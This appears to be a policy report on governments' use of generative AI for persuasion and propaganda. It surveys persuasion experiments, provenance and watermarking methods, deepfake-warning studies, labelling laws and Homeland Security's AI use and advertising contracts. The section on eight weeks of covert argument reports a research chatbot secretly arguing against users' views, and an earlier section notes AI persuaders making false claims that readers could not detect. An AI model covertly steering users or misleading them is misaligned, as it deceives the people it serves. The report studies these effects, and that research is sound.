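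A later experiment, *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, compared articles about the war in Ukraine that a Russian-backed propaganda site had published before and after it began using AI. The site published much more afterward, and its articles were no less credible or persuasive to readers, according to Dolan (2025).

### AI against expert persuaders

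GPT-3 is now very old, and its successors can hold a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with skilled people in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. In the first experiment, the median conversation with a persuader lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

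| Persuader | Average shift beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the subjects, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

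The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Participants could hardly tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. A government that used generative AI carelessly could therefore expect little resistance from the people it misinformed.

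In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the team could not distinguish from zero. A government that wanted to influence a vote would therefore get more from a conversation in the final week than from one several months earlier.

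### Eight weeks of covert argument

The people in those experiments were paid participants who stayed for the whole conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

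- One group used a version that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Another group used the ordinary version throughout.
- The last group used the ordinary version and then, after eight weeks, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or about half a point. When the researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote, the covert campaign shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The plausible range for the covert campaign's effect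 ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so it might have won no votes.

One reason was that the chatbot rarely raised basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

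People in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. On this evidence, a government that put arguments for its policies into a chatbot that helps people claim benefits would change few minds and might drive some people away from a service they need.

### Why a post may do less than a conversation

A chatbot can answer a person's particular objection and keep adding facts, but a meme can't reply, and many of the official AI images contain no argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to either a conversation with an AI model or a fixed AI-written message. The conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive, depending on the model, so the fixed messages still had a considerable effect on people who read them.

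Many people would not have read these messages outside a survey. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues had told participants to watch a persuasive video carefully, so they asked experts how much of the effect would remain in YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. The median expert expected about 14 per cent. At that rate, a message that moved opinion by 10 points in a survey would move it by 1.4 points in ordinary use. This figure is an informed guess, and it may be too high for a post that people can scroll past in a second.

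Traditional political advertising also has small effects. Velez and colleagues compare their covert result with the effect of campaign advertisements on candidates' popularity, which Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured in 59 randomised experiments. Those experiments are probably the best available guide to the effects of the government-paid television spots of autumn 2026, because one of the spots was almost identical to an advertisement from Trump's 2024 campaign.

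A small effect can still matter if enough people see the message. If a post changed one vote in every thousand and reached 20 million voters, it would change 20,000 votes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. Governments can reach large audiences through their official accounts, and generative AI lets them publish more often. But the thousandth post may reach mostly the same people as the first, and there is no good evidence that it would add to the effect of the earlier posts.

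A realistic fake may also work differently from an argument. The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong falsely showed her crying during her arrest, but it made no political argument. Readers in the GPT-3 experiment accepted unfamiliar claims fairly readily, so such a picture could be quite effective at misleading people about an event even if it persuaded nobody to support the government's immigration policy. Text experiments can't show how large that effect would be.

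A change in opinion is also a poor guide to recruitment. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to change people's opinions and get them to act, for example by signing real petitions or giving money. In experiments with 14,779 people, the AI had sizeable effects on actions, but these were not correlated with its effects on attitudes. Homeland Security's posts could therefore attract applicants without making its policies more popular, or win public support without filling any jobs.

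### What the president's voice adds

The chatbot experiments also leave out the speaker, the most distinctive feature of government persuasion. The most relevant experiment on the speaker's influence did not use AI. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, played recordings to more than 13,000 Republicans and Democrats around the 2020 election. Some people heard Barack Obama or Donald Trump speak for or against immigration, others heard an actor read the same words, and a control group heard nothing. A further group heard the presidents pardon Thanksgiving turkeys, to test whether a president's voice alone affected people's answers, and it had no detectable effect.

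The immigration speeches moved beliefs by about 2 to 8 per cent in the direction of the message, and in nearly every case the words produced most of the effect. The president's voice added to the effect only when he told his own party something it didn't expect. When Trump spoke in favour of immigrants, for example, his voice accounted for roughly half of the effect on Republicans.

A president's party already expects him to attack illegal immigration, so his voice may add little to one more post doing so. But the experiment didn't remove the authority of his office, because people who heard the actor knew the words came from a presidential speech. It therefore doesn't show whether a post from a government account persuades more than the same post from a stranger.

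Open partisanship may also reduce a speaker's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison found this for chatbots in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). If the same is true of government accounts, constantly mocking Democrats could make them less likely to believe an official message about vaccines or storms.

### Radio under authoritarian rule

There is historical evidence of much larger effects. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with good and poor radio reception. Before 1933, when democratic governments controlled political broadcasts, radio reduced support for the Nazis. After Hitler became chancellor and his government took over the stations, radio increased the Nazi vote within weeks. Later broadcasts made people more likely to denounce Jews where antisemitism was already strong, but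 backfired where it had historically been weak.

In Rwanda, hills blocked the signal of the extremist radio station RTLM in some villages but not in others nearby. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared these villages and attributed about a tenth of participation in the 1994 genocide to the station's broadcasts.

These findings are evidence that propaganda can work. They also suggest that it works best on people who are already inclined to agree, and that it can move them to act. But radio had few competitors in either country, and the Rwandan broadcasts came in the middle of a war. An American who sees an official meme can read many replies underneath it. The radio studies are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a Truth Social post, though they do warn of what state media can do when its rivals are weak.

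### Propaganda as a show of strength

Some governments publish propaganda so crude that hardly anyone could believe it. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang argued that a government can use such propaganda to show that it is strong, without expecting to convince people that it is good. Only a government with great resources can put one message everywhere and make people sit through it. Citizens may privately laugh at the message but still conclude that opposing the government would be dangerous.

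Huang tested the idea with a survey at a Chinese university that required students to take political education. Students who knew the official messages better were no more satisfied with the political system, but they were more likely to think the government was strong and less willing to take part in dissent. A survey can't prove that the messages caused this, so in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) he ran experiments that exposed Chinese participants to heavy-handed propaganda. The propaganda lowered their opinion of the government but also made them less willing to protest.

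The theory could explain why an administration keeps publishing posts that most people dislike. If 70 per cent of people in a poll disapproved, the posts would have failed if they were meant to persuade, but not if they were meant to show critics that their disapproval makes no difference.

The idea that such messages signal a government's strength fits the United States only in part. A signal of strength has to be something a weak government couldn't produce, and anyone can now make an AI image for almost nothing. American officials also can't force people to watch their posts, and they can't silence the replies. The government's conduct around a post could still show power, as when it arrested Levy Armstrong, published an altered photograph of her and kept posting after people had exposed the change. That conduct might frighten a protester more than the quality of the picture would. No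 known study has tested this, and the conduct might equally make some people angry enough to join the next protest.

### The missing experiment

A good experiment would vary both the message and the apparent speaker. Researchers could photograph an actor in a staged arrest and make four posts about it: a plain written statement, the photograph, an obvious AI cartoon and a version of the photograph with AI-generated tears. Each post would seem to come either from a government department or from a private supporter. A different group would see each of the eight combinations, and a ninth would see an unrelated post.

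Comparing the cartoon with the written statement would show what the picture adds, and comparing the two photographs would show what the false tears add. Comparing the department's post with the supporter's would show the effect of the official source. The experiment could also vary whether a picture is labeled as AI-generated, because *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written policy messages, not pictures.

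The researchers should ask about each effect separately. They would ask participants what they think of the policy and the president, whether they plan to vote, whether they would attend a lawful protest and how powerful they think the government is. They would also ask whether the woman cried, and how much participants trust the next official photograph they see. They should ask these questions before participants see the post, straight afterwards and again a month later.

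A second stage would test the posts in ordinary use. Like Velez and colleagues, the researchers could pay people to use an app for two months. The app would display participants' normal social media feeds, with more official posts for a randomly chosen group. Such a study would have to be large. The eight-week chatbot experiment had 2,566 people in its final comparison, and its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in its estimate, was 0.018 standard deviations. A conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 requires a standard error of about 0.012. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, the researchers would need roughly 5,600 participants to compare just two groups.

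Testing recruitment advertisements would require the government's help. Homeland Security could run an AI-made advertisement in some randomly chosen cities and an ordinary one in others, then count completed applications. The test would cost little and give taxpayers better evidence of the advertisement's effect than view counts do.

The altered photograph raises an ethical problem, because telling people afterwards that a picture was false doesn't fully remove the impression it made. Using an actor avoids harming a real defendant, but participants might still leave with a false belief about how their government behaves. The researchers could instead use real posts by officials, though many participants would already have seen them.

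## Whether labels and provenance records solve the problem

A government that publishes an AI-made picture can disclose who is speaking and whether the scene is synthetic. The words "Paid for by the U.S. Government" on the television spots of autumn 2026 disclosed the speaker, while an "AI" badge on a cartoon discloses how it was made. US spending law forbids agencies to hide their role but doesn't require them to disclose their use of AI. Most proposals to fill that gap involve visible labels, technical records that software can check, or both.

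### How a provenance record works

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that describes how the file was made and edited. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from a coalition that Microsoft and other companies founded in 2021.

Suppose a military photographer takes a picture of a ship with a camera that supports the standard. The camera records a few facts, such as its model and the time. It also calculates a hash of the image, a short string of characters that would be completely different if even one pixel changed, and adds it to the record. The camera then signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the private key.

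The provenance record is usually stored in the image file. If a press officer crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record containing a new hash, a note of the crop and a reference to the camera's record. Like a camera, an AI image generator can create the first record in a chain, and that record can label the picture as synthetic.

To check the file, a viewer's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the recorded one, tests the signature and looks up the signer on a list of trusted certificates. If everything matches, the file has not changed since the last signature. If someone has altered it without adding a record, the hashes differ and the check fails. If the file has no record, the viewer can't tell from the check whether it is genuine, because most genuine photographs don't have one either.

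A valid record doesn't prove that a picture is truthful. Poynter, a journalism institute, compares Content Credentials to a nutrition label, which lists what is in food so that buyers can judge it for themselves. A digitally signed photograph of a staged arrest would pass every check. The deportation video that ICE's producers were asked to cut women from would also pass, if the producers had recorded the cuts.

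But the signature can help show who published an image. If the White House signed everything it published, fact-checkers could quickly dismiss a forgery such as the November 2026 picture of Trump as a redcoat. If it signed only some of its images, a missing signature would be weak evidence of forgery.

### Where the records get lost

Provenance records depend on cooperation at every step. The publisher has to use software that writes a record, and often has to turn that feature on. MIT Technology Review reported in February 2026 that Adobe's software automatically attached AI labels only to wholly AI-generated content and left it to users to label partial edits. This is a serious gap for government images, because a small change to a real photograph can be far more deceptive than a fully synthetic picture.

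Platforms can then remove the labels a publisher has attached, as the same report noted of X. The report also found no labels on DVIDS, the Pentagon's website for official images, although Adobe had said the site would display them. The Pentagon's failure is harder to excuse than a platform's, because the department controls both the pictures and the site and has good reason to want people to believe its genuine photographs.

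Losing the provenance record also makes official AI posts harder to count. The Department of Homeland Security has disclosed that it uses AI video generators, but outsiders can't verify whether a particular post came from one, according to GovTech's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*. Adobe lets users mark a video as AI-generated, but the mark is sometimes lost when the video is uploaded and shared.

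Even a provenance record that stays intact may be unreliable if the device that created it was insecure. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* (2026) concludes that an ordinary camera with no internet connection can't support high-confidence results. Someone with access to the camera might extract its key and use it to sign a fake. Microsoft recommends storing the key in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that makes it hard to extract.

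### How a watermark differs

A watermark is a signal in the content. An image generator can adjust many pixels slightly, in a pattern too faint for people to see, and a detector can later test for the pattern. Because the signal is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot, which would lose an attached record. But a watermark holds much less information than an attached record, and may reveal only which company's tools someone used. Heavy editing can damage it, and many generators don't add one. Google's detector gave contradictory results for the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

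Other detectors use an image's appearance, rather than a planted signal, to estimate how likely it is that AI made it. On 29 June 2026 Trump posted a picture of a huge golden eagle hanging from the White House's columns, calling it a gift for the building's "250th Birthday Year". The White House account on X also posted it, according to Henderson (2026), in *Metadata reveals Trump post about 'golden gift' to US*. Payne (2026), in *Trump Posted AI-Generated Photo Of Golden Eagle 'Gifted' To White House*, checked the picture with two tools. Google's assistant, Gemini, reported that someone had generated or edited it with Google AI. Hive Moderation, which estimates probabilities, put the likelihood that AI made it at only 63 per cent. Payne also searched for news of a real eagle and found none, which was probably better evidence than Hive's score.

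A photograph of a White House column was harder to judge. In October 2026, Trump posted pictures of restoration work on Truth Social, including one of an old column beside the same column supposedly restored. Google's detection tool flagged the restored version as "made or edited with OpenAI", according to *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026), gen-ai.news' summary of a report by The Verge. Reddit users had noticed that the restored column had more steps on one side than the other, and that neither number matched the "before" picture.

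The tool's result and the mismatched steps together make AI editing very likely, but they don't show what the editor changed. Someone may have tidied a genuine photograph of finished work, which would be a cosmetic edit, or altered a photograph of the old column to show work that nobody had done, which would be false evidence about a public building. A flag that covers both "made" and "edited" could not distinguish these cases, but a full provenance record could have done so by including the original photograph and a list of changes.

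Outsiders discovered the AI use in both cases after the posts were circulating. Checking has since become easier because Google opened a public website for its SynthID detector in October. But the site mainly helps with images from Google's own systems, according to gen-ai.news, and a viewer has to be suspicious enough to use it.

Microsoft proposes linking the two methods. A publisher attaches a signed record to an image and hides a watermark in the image that points to a stored copy of the record. If a platform strips the record, software can use the watermark to recover it. Microsoft also examined fingerprinting, in which software compares an image with a database of known ones. It judged fingerprints useful for investigators but too unreliable to support high confidence, and potentially expensive at scale.

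Linking also makes it harder to use the system to deceive viewers. Microsoft warns of attacks that make real content look synthetic, or synthetic content look real. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph of police violence could use an AI tool to change a patch of sky, then point to the resulting "AI" label. Microsoft suggests showing viewers which parts of the picture were edited. It is also wary of visible marks without a signed record, because anyone can paste a badge onto a picture, and viewers who trust the badge may not check further.

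### What a warning does to a fake confession

All of these methods depend on people disregarding a picture once they learn it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people do so, using three experiments with a total of 673 participants.

In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. The researchers filmed a real version with an actor and made a deepfake by swapping in another man's face. A control version showed the same scene with slot machine noise covering the confession. In the third experiment, British participants watched a vegan influencer admit that she had eaten meat. The researchers made her deepfake with generative AI trained on a three-minute video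 of the actor.

Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and the rest read no warning. Afterwards they rated the person's guilt and explained their answer. The table shows how many thought the person was guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

| Version and warning | Official, 2022 | Official, 2023 | Influencer, 2024 |
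|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, no warning | Not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake, general warning | Not tested | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Fake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real, no warning | Not tested | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real, specific warning | Not tested | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession covered by noise | 12.0% | 10.4% | Not tested |

The specific warning therefore helped a good deal, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the fake video. This was only partly because they didn't believe the warning. In the first experiment, 52 people who had read the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of them still used its content to conclude that Carter was guilty.

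Careless labelling can make people discount real videos. When the researchers falsely warned people that the genuine confession was a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent in the second experiment. A false label could help an official caught on camera in the same way. The general warning also made people less sure of Carter's guilt, but did not make them more likely to think that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings because they may encourage cynicism about all videos.

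Most groups in the experiments contained only 34 to 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Both characters were invented, and participants knew little about them apart from what the video showed. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, as a filmgoer accepts that a character is a thief. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule out explanations like this. Someone who knew a real defendant, or had seen other evidence, might rely less on a fake.

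A larger study found the same general pattern. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 British participants a briefing on a fictional hit-and-run. Most then saw a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably a deepfake, and so its content was likely false, reduced belief in the politician's guilt. But participants who read the warning still believed in his guilt more than those who never saw the video. The researchers made the video with Synthesia, whose stock avatars appeared as newsreaders on Venezuelan state television.

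Fact-checks published after a fake have a similar weakness. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports a study in which fabricated clips reduced support for the candidates they targeted, and standard fact-checks didn't fully restore it. A late label on an official fake would probably help less than an early one, since many viewers never return to a post.

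### Labels on persuasive text and official advice

A policy argument isn't false merely because software wrote it, so there is less reason to expect a label to change its effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message on one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved support by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Most people believed the label they saw, but the labels didn't significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

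*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a British experiment in which 3,861 adults saw a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, a note at the end said that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy, but it didn't reduce their support for it. A ministry that labelled its AI-written arguments might therefore lose a little credibility without losing support for its policies.

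The closest test of official messages used health advice. In December 2024 Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, showed 1,500 American adults four posts from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), on subjects such as melanoma and hearing loss. The posts were real ones that, as far as the researchers knew, people had made. The researchers varied what participants learned about AI:

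- Some saw a badge, modelled on Content Credentials, and a caption stating that AI had generated or edited the post.
- Some saw no mention of AI, or a statement that the agency had not used it.
- Some learned only after the last post that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI and decided not to disclose it.

An upfront label lowered the posts' credibility by about 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. People who saw one also answered fewer questions about the advice correctly. Long and colleagues describe this as learning 17 per cent less, but their figure appears to be the drop in the odds of a correct answer. With average scores of about 6.3 out of 8, that means only roughly three percentage points fewer correct answers. Labels that read "edited" and "generated" did not differ significantly in their effects, which suggests that labelling light use of AI would harm an agency's message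 about as much as labelling heavy use.

Late exposure hurt the agency most, lowering trust in the CDC by half a point more than an upfront label did. An agency therefore does better to disclose if it expects exposure, but has a reason to stay silent if it expects nobody to find out. Detection tools make exposure more likely, so they could encourage honest labelling even where no law requires it. This argument is weaker for a White House that answers exposure with "the memes will continue". The experiment also tested uncontroversial advice from a fairly trusted agency, not an attack on an opponent.

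Disclosure has a drawback in other settings too. *Unspectacular Feed (2026)*, which reviews research on AI labels, cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that that person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. An honest communicator may resent a rule that penalises accurate, AI-assisted advice along with fakes.

Labels can even favour false claims. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested short science texts on 433 people and found that an AI label made true posts less credible and false ones more credible, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. This was one experiment on science posts, so the result may not hold for every government message, but it illustrates the weakness of a label that describes how a post was made but not whether it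 is true.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the broadest rule that clearly covers governments. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act calls these users "deployers" and expressly includes public authorities among them. It defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so an obvious cartoon is not covered.

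The labelling duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and publishers don't have to label older content, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). It therefore doesn't cover the AI-made videos from Hungary's election that April. A separate duty requires companies that supply generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission also published a voluntary code on how to do this (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

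Article 50 has several exceptions that matter for governments:

- Users need not disclose a deepfake if the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act*. This could cover a fake identity in an undercover operation. A video boasting about arrests would be much harder to fit under it, because publicity is not investigation.
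- Evident satire, art and fiction still need a disclosure, but the publisher can place it so that it doesn't spoil the work. Mondaq, discussing draft guidelines, reads "evidently" to mean that ambiguous works don't qualify. An official could hardly claim this exception for a realistic picture by calling it a meme after people complained.
- AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a human has reviewed it properly and someone takes editorial responsibility. Guest articles like those of Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, could probably still appear without a label if he and the newspapers had checked them.

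The Act also leaves national security to the member states, so a defence ministry's wartime deepfakes might escape it.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply mainly to online services. AI services must add visible labels to realistic content and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms must check for hidden labels and flag content that has them, and users must declare any AI-made material they post. The rules for users formally cover a state broadcaster's account too, but the regulators answer to the same leadership as the broadcaster.

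California enacted two relevant laws in 2024. SB 896 requires state agencies that use generative AI to communicate directly with people about services and benefits to include a notice and directions for reaching a human. It would cover an AI-written message about food aid, but probably not the parodies that Governor Gavin Newsom's press office posts. The AI Transparency Act requires large AI suppliers to put hidden markings in their output and offer a free detection tool. An amendment requires large platforms to show provenance data starting in 2027 and forbids them from knowingly removing it, which addresses the failure on X. Many other states regulate deepfakes in election advertising, but their rules mostly concern candidates and campaigns rather than agencies.

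In October 2023 President Biden ordered the federal budget office to write guidance for agencies on labelling their own synthetic content. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the budget office appears not to have issued any such guidance. Its April 2025 rules on agencies' use of AI concentrate on systems that affect important decisions about people, rather than on publicity. In December 2025 Representatives Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Republican, introduced the REAL Act. The bill would require federal officials to put a clear disclaimer on AI-generated content, but it has not become law.

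| Rule | Does it bind the government? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, apart from national security | National market surveillance authorities |
| China's labelling measures | It binds services and users, with no special duty for state bodies | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
| California's SB 896 | Yes, state agencies writing about services and benefits | The state itself, with no specific fine |
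| California's AI Transparency Act | No, it binds AI suppliers and platforms | The state attorney general and local government lawyers |
| US federal guidance | No general duty to label AI-made publicity | Nobody |
| REAL Act | It would bind federal officials | Not in force |

Even in Europe, labelling rules are hard to enforce against a government. Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), but a ministry has no turnover, and each country decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined. A national regulator would also have to act against the government that funds it. US states generally can't regulate federal agencies, so California could not order the White House to label a post.

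Rules for suppliers may reach further. If a company marks every image to comply with European or Californian law, its American government customers will publish marked images whether or not they want to. Outsiders could then identify more official posts as AI-generated, if officials use a mainstream tool and platforms don't remove the marks.

### How a label can excuse a falsehood

The best argument for labels is that they are cheap and don't require anyone to decide political disputes. In the experiments, a specific warning also kept many people from relying on a fake confession. Provenance records also weaken the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake, because an honest official could quickly answer such a claim with a signed original.

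Critics reply that an official could treat the label as permission. If the Labor Department's invented video of apprentices entering a factory carried a small "Made with AI" badge, viewers might still believe that the factory existed and that the department had used software to illustrate it, as companies do in advertisements. The department could then answer any complaint by pointing to the badge. Balázs Orbán's office gave this kind of answer in Hungary when it said it had disclosed that his video of an invented conversation wasn't real.

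A more useful label would state what is false, such as "No such factory exists." *Unspectacular Feed* similarly distinguishes labels that describe how a post was made from labels that warn it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings did more to discourage sharing. A government is unlikely to put such a warning on its own message, because a government willing to admit that a picture is misleading would probably not publish it. Independent fact-checkers or platforms would have to add the warning, and only after people had already seen the post.

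Labelling some content may also make people trust the rest too much, since readers may assume, as Wang and colleagues note, that an unlabelled item is human-made and therefore more reliable. If agencies label their harmless cartoons but leave one altered photograph unmarked, the labels on the cartoons could make the photograph more convincing.

It is therefore better to forbid some official fakes than to label them. A label on a false picture of a defendant would reduce the harm, but judging by Clark and Lewandowsky's results, perhaps half of its viewers might still draw conclusions from her face. Britain's rule that government communicators may not alter material in a way that changes its meaning would forbid such a picture. Labels are better suited to realistic illustrations that have a legitimate use, such as a picture of a planned hospital.

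## Who supplies the tools and the campaigns

European and Californian labelling rules affect American officials mainly through the companies that sell them software. The supply chain starts with a model developer, such as Google, which trains a video generator. A reseller with a federal contract often sells the licences. Agency staff can make videos themselves, or the agency can hire an advertising contractor, which may pay another firm to do the filming. A media buyer purchases airtime and online ad space, and a broadcaster or platform shows the video. When staff make a meme and post it themselves, no contractor or media buyer is involved.

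| Link in the chain | Example at Homeland Security | What it can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Google, Adobe | Requests typed into its service, unless the contract limits access |
| Software reseller | Not known | The order for licences |
| Agency | Office of Public Affairs | Requests, drafts and the final post |
| Advertising contractor | Safe America Media | The brief and the final advertisement |
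| Production firm | The Strategy Group | The script and the footage |
| Media buyer | Smart Media Group | The advertisement, its budget and its intended audience |
| Broadcaster or platform | Fox News, YouTube | The advertisement and its sponsor |

Google develops one of the video generators that the Department of Homeland Security uses. It also owns YouTube, where the department spent $297,100 on advertisements in about three weeks of October 2025, according to NOTUS's *DHS Is Spending Big on Self-Deportation Ads Praising Trump During the Shutdown*. Google may see only a request for a clip of a border fence when the department uses the generator, but on YouTube it can see the finished advertisement, who paid for it and which viewers they wanted to reach.

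### Homeland Security's AI use inventory

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. Homeland Security's latest, posted on 28 January 2026, lists more than 200 active uses, nearly 37 per cent more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

The department listed Google's Veo 3 and Adobe Firefly for editing images, videos and other public affairs materials, and estimated that it had between 100 and 1,000 licences for them. It was using Veo 3 through Flow, a Google tool that generates clips with dialogue and background noise and lets users assemble them into complete videos. GovTech called this the first concrete evidence that the department used such generators for public material. The department also listed Microsoft's Copilot Chat for writing first drafts of documents.

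The licence figure is a poor guide to how much AI-made material the department published, because one licence could produce hundreds of videos or none. The estimate also doesn't separate Veo from Firefly. The wide range probably comes from a standard form. OSHRC, a small federal commission that hears workplace safety disputes, entered a yes, a product name and the range "1-100" under the same heading in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025).

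The form is short because the White House Office of Management and Budget asked for very little information. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including editing public affairs videos, booking travel and unlocking a phone with a face scan. For other uses, an agency may have to describe the problem it wants to solve, the system's output, the start date and the supplier.

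Agencies must report "high-impact" uses of AI separately and in more detail. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. A fake video of a defendant would probably not qualify, because it could do her great harm without being the basis for any decision.

The inventory therefore doesn't show which posts staff made with AI, who approved them or whether anyone kept the prompts. The department updated the inventory in July 2026, months after an April deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes changes to law enforcement and screening systems, but no changes to the entry on video tools.

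Other agencies' entries offer little help. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 individual uses across 56 agencies, about twice the previous year's total, but appears to leave out the collective entries. The budget office exempts the entire Defense Department from the inventories, so they don't show how it made its videos about the war with Iran. The White House press office is not known to have published a list of its tools either.

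The budget office could fix much of this by taking public affairs videos off the list of routine uses and asking agencies to link to the posts they made with AI. Staff already know which posts those are, so the extra work would be small.

### The $220 million advertising campaign

Homeland Security's largest known persuasion campaign began in February 2025, soon after Kristi Noem became secretary. The advertisements told immigrants without legal status to leave and others not to come illegally. Noem starred in them, and in the first ones she thanked Trump for securing the border.

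The Department of Homeland Security skipped the usual open competition for its ad contracts, citing the national emergency Trump had declared at the southern border. It argued that any delay would help smugglers spread misinformation, ProPublica reported. Officials identified four companies that could do the work, partly from "industry publications", according to The Daily Wire's *Docs Show DHS Specifically Steered $200M Ad Contracts*. One of them, Safe America Media, had existed for only a week when it won a contract on 13 February. Its address was the home of Michael McElwain, a Republican operative. The other winner, People Who Think, had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) objected that this company got its contract three days after the department first asked for bids.

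Federal rules allow agencies to limit competition in an emergency. But if a rival sues, the agency has to show that the need was urgent, that it did not cause the urgency itself, and that it approached as many firms as was practicable (Ouellette, 2026, *DHS Update*). The department also did not publish the notice normally required before an award, although no exception seems to have applied. As a result, other advertising firms did not know about the contract and could not object to it.

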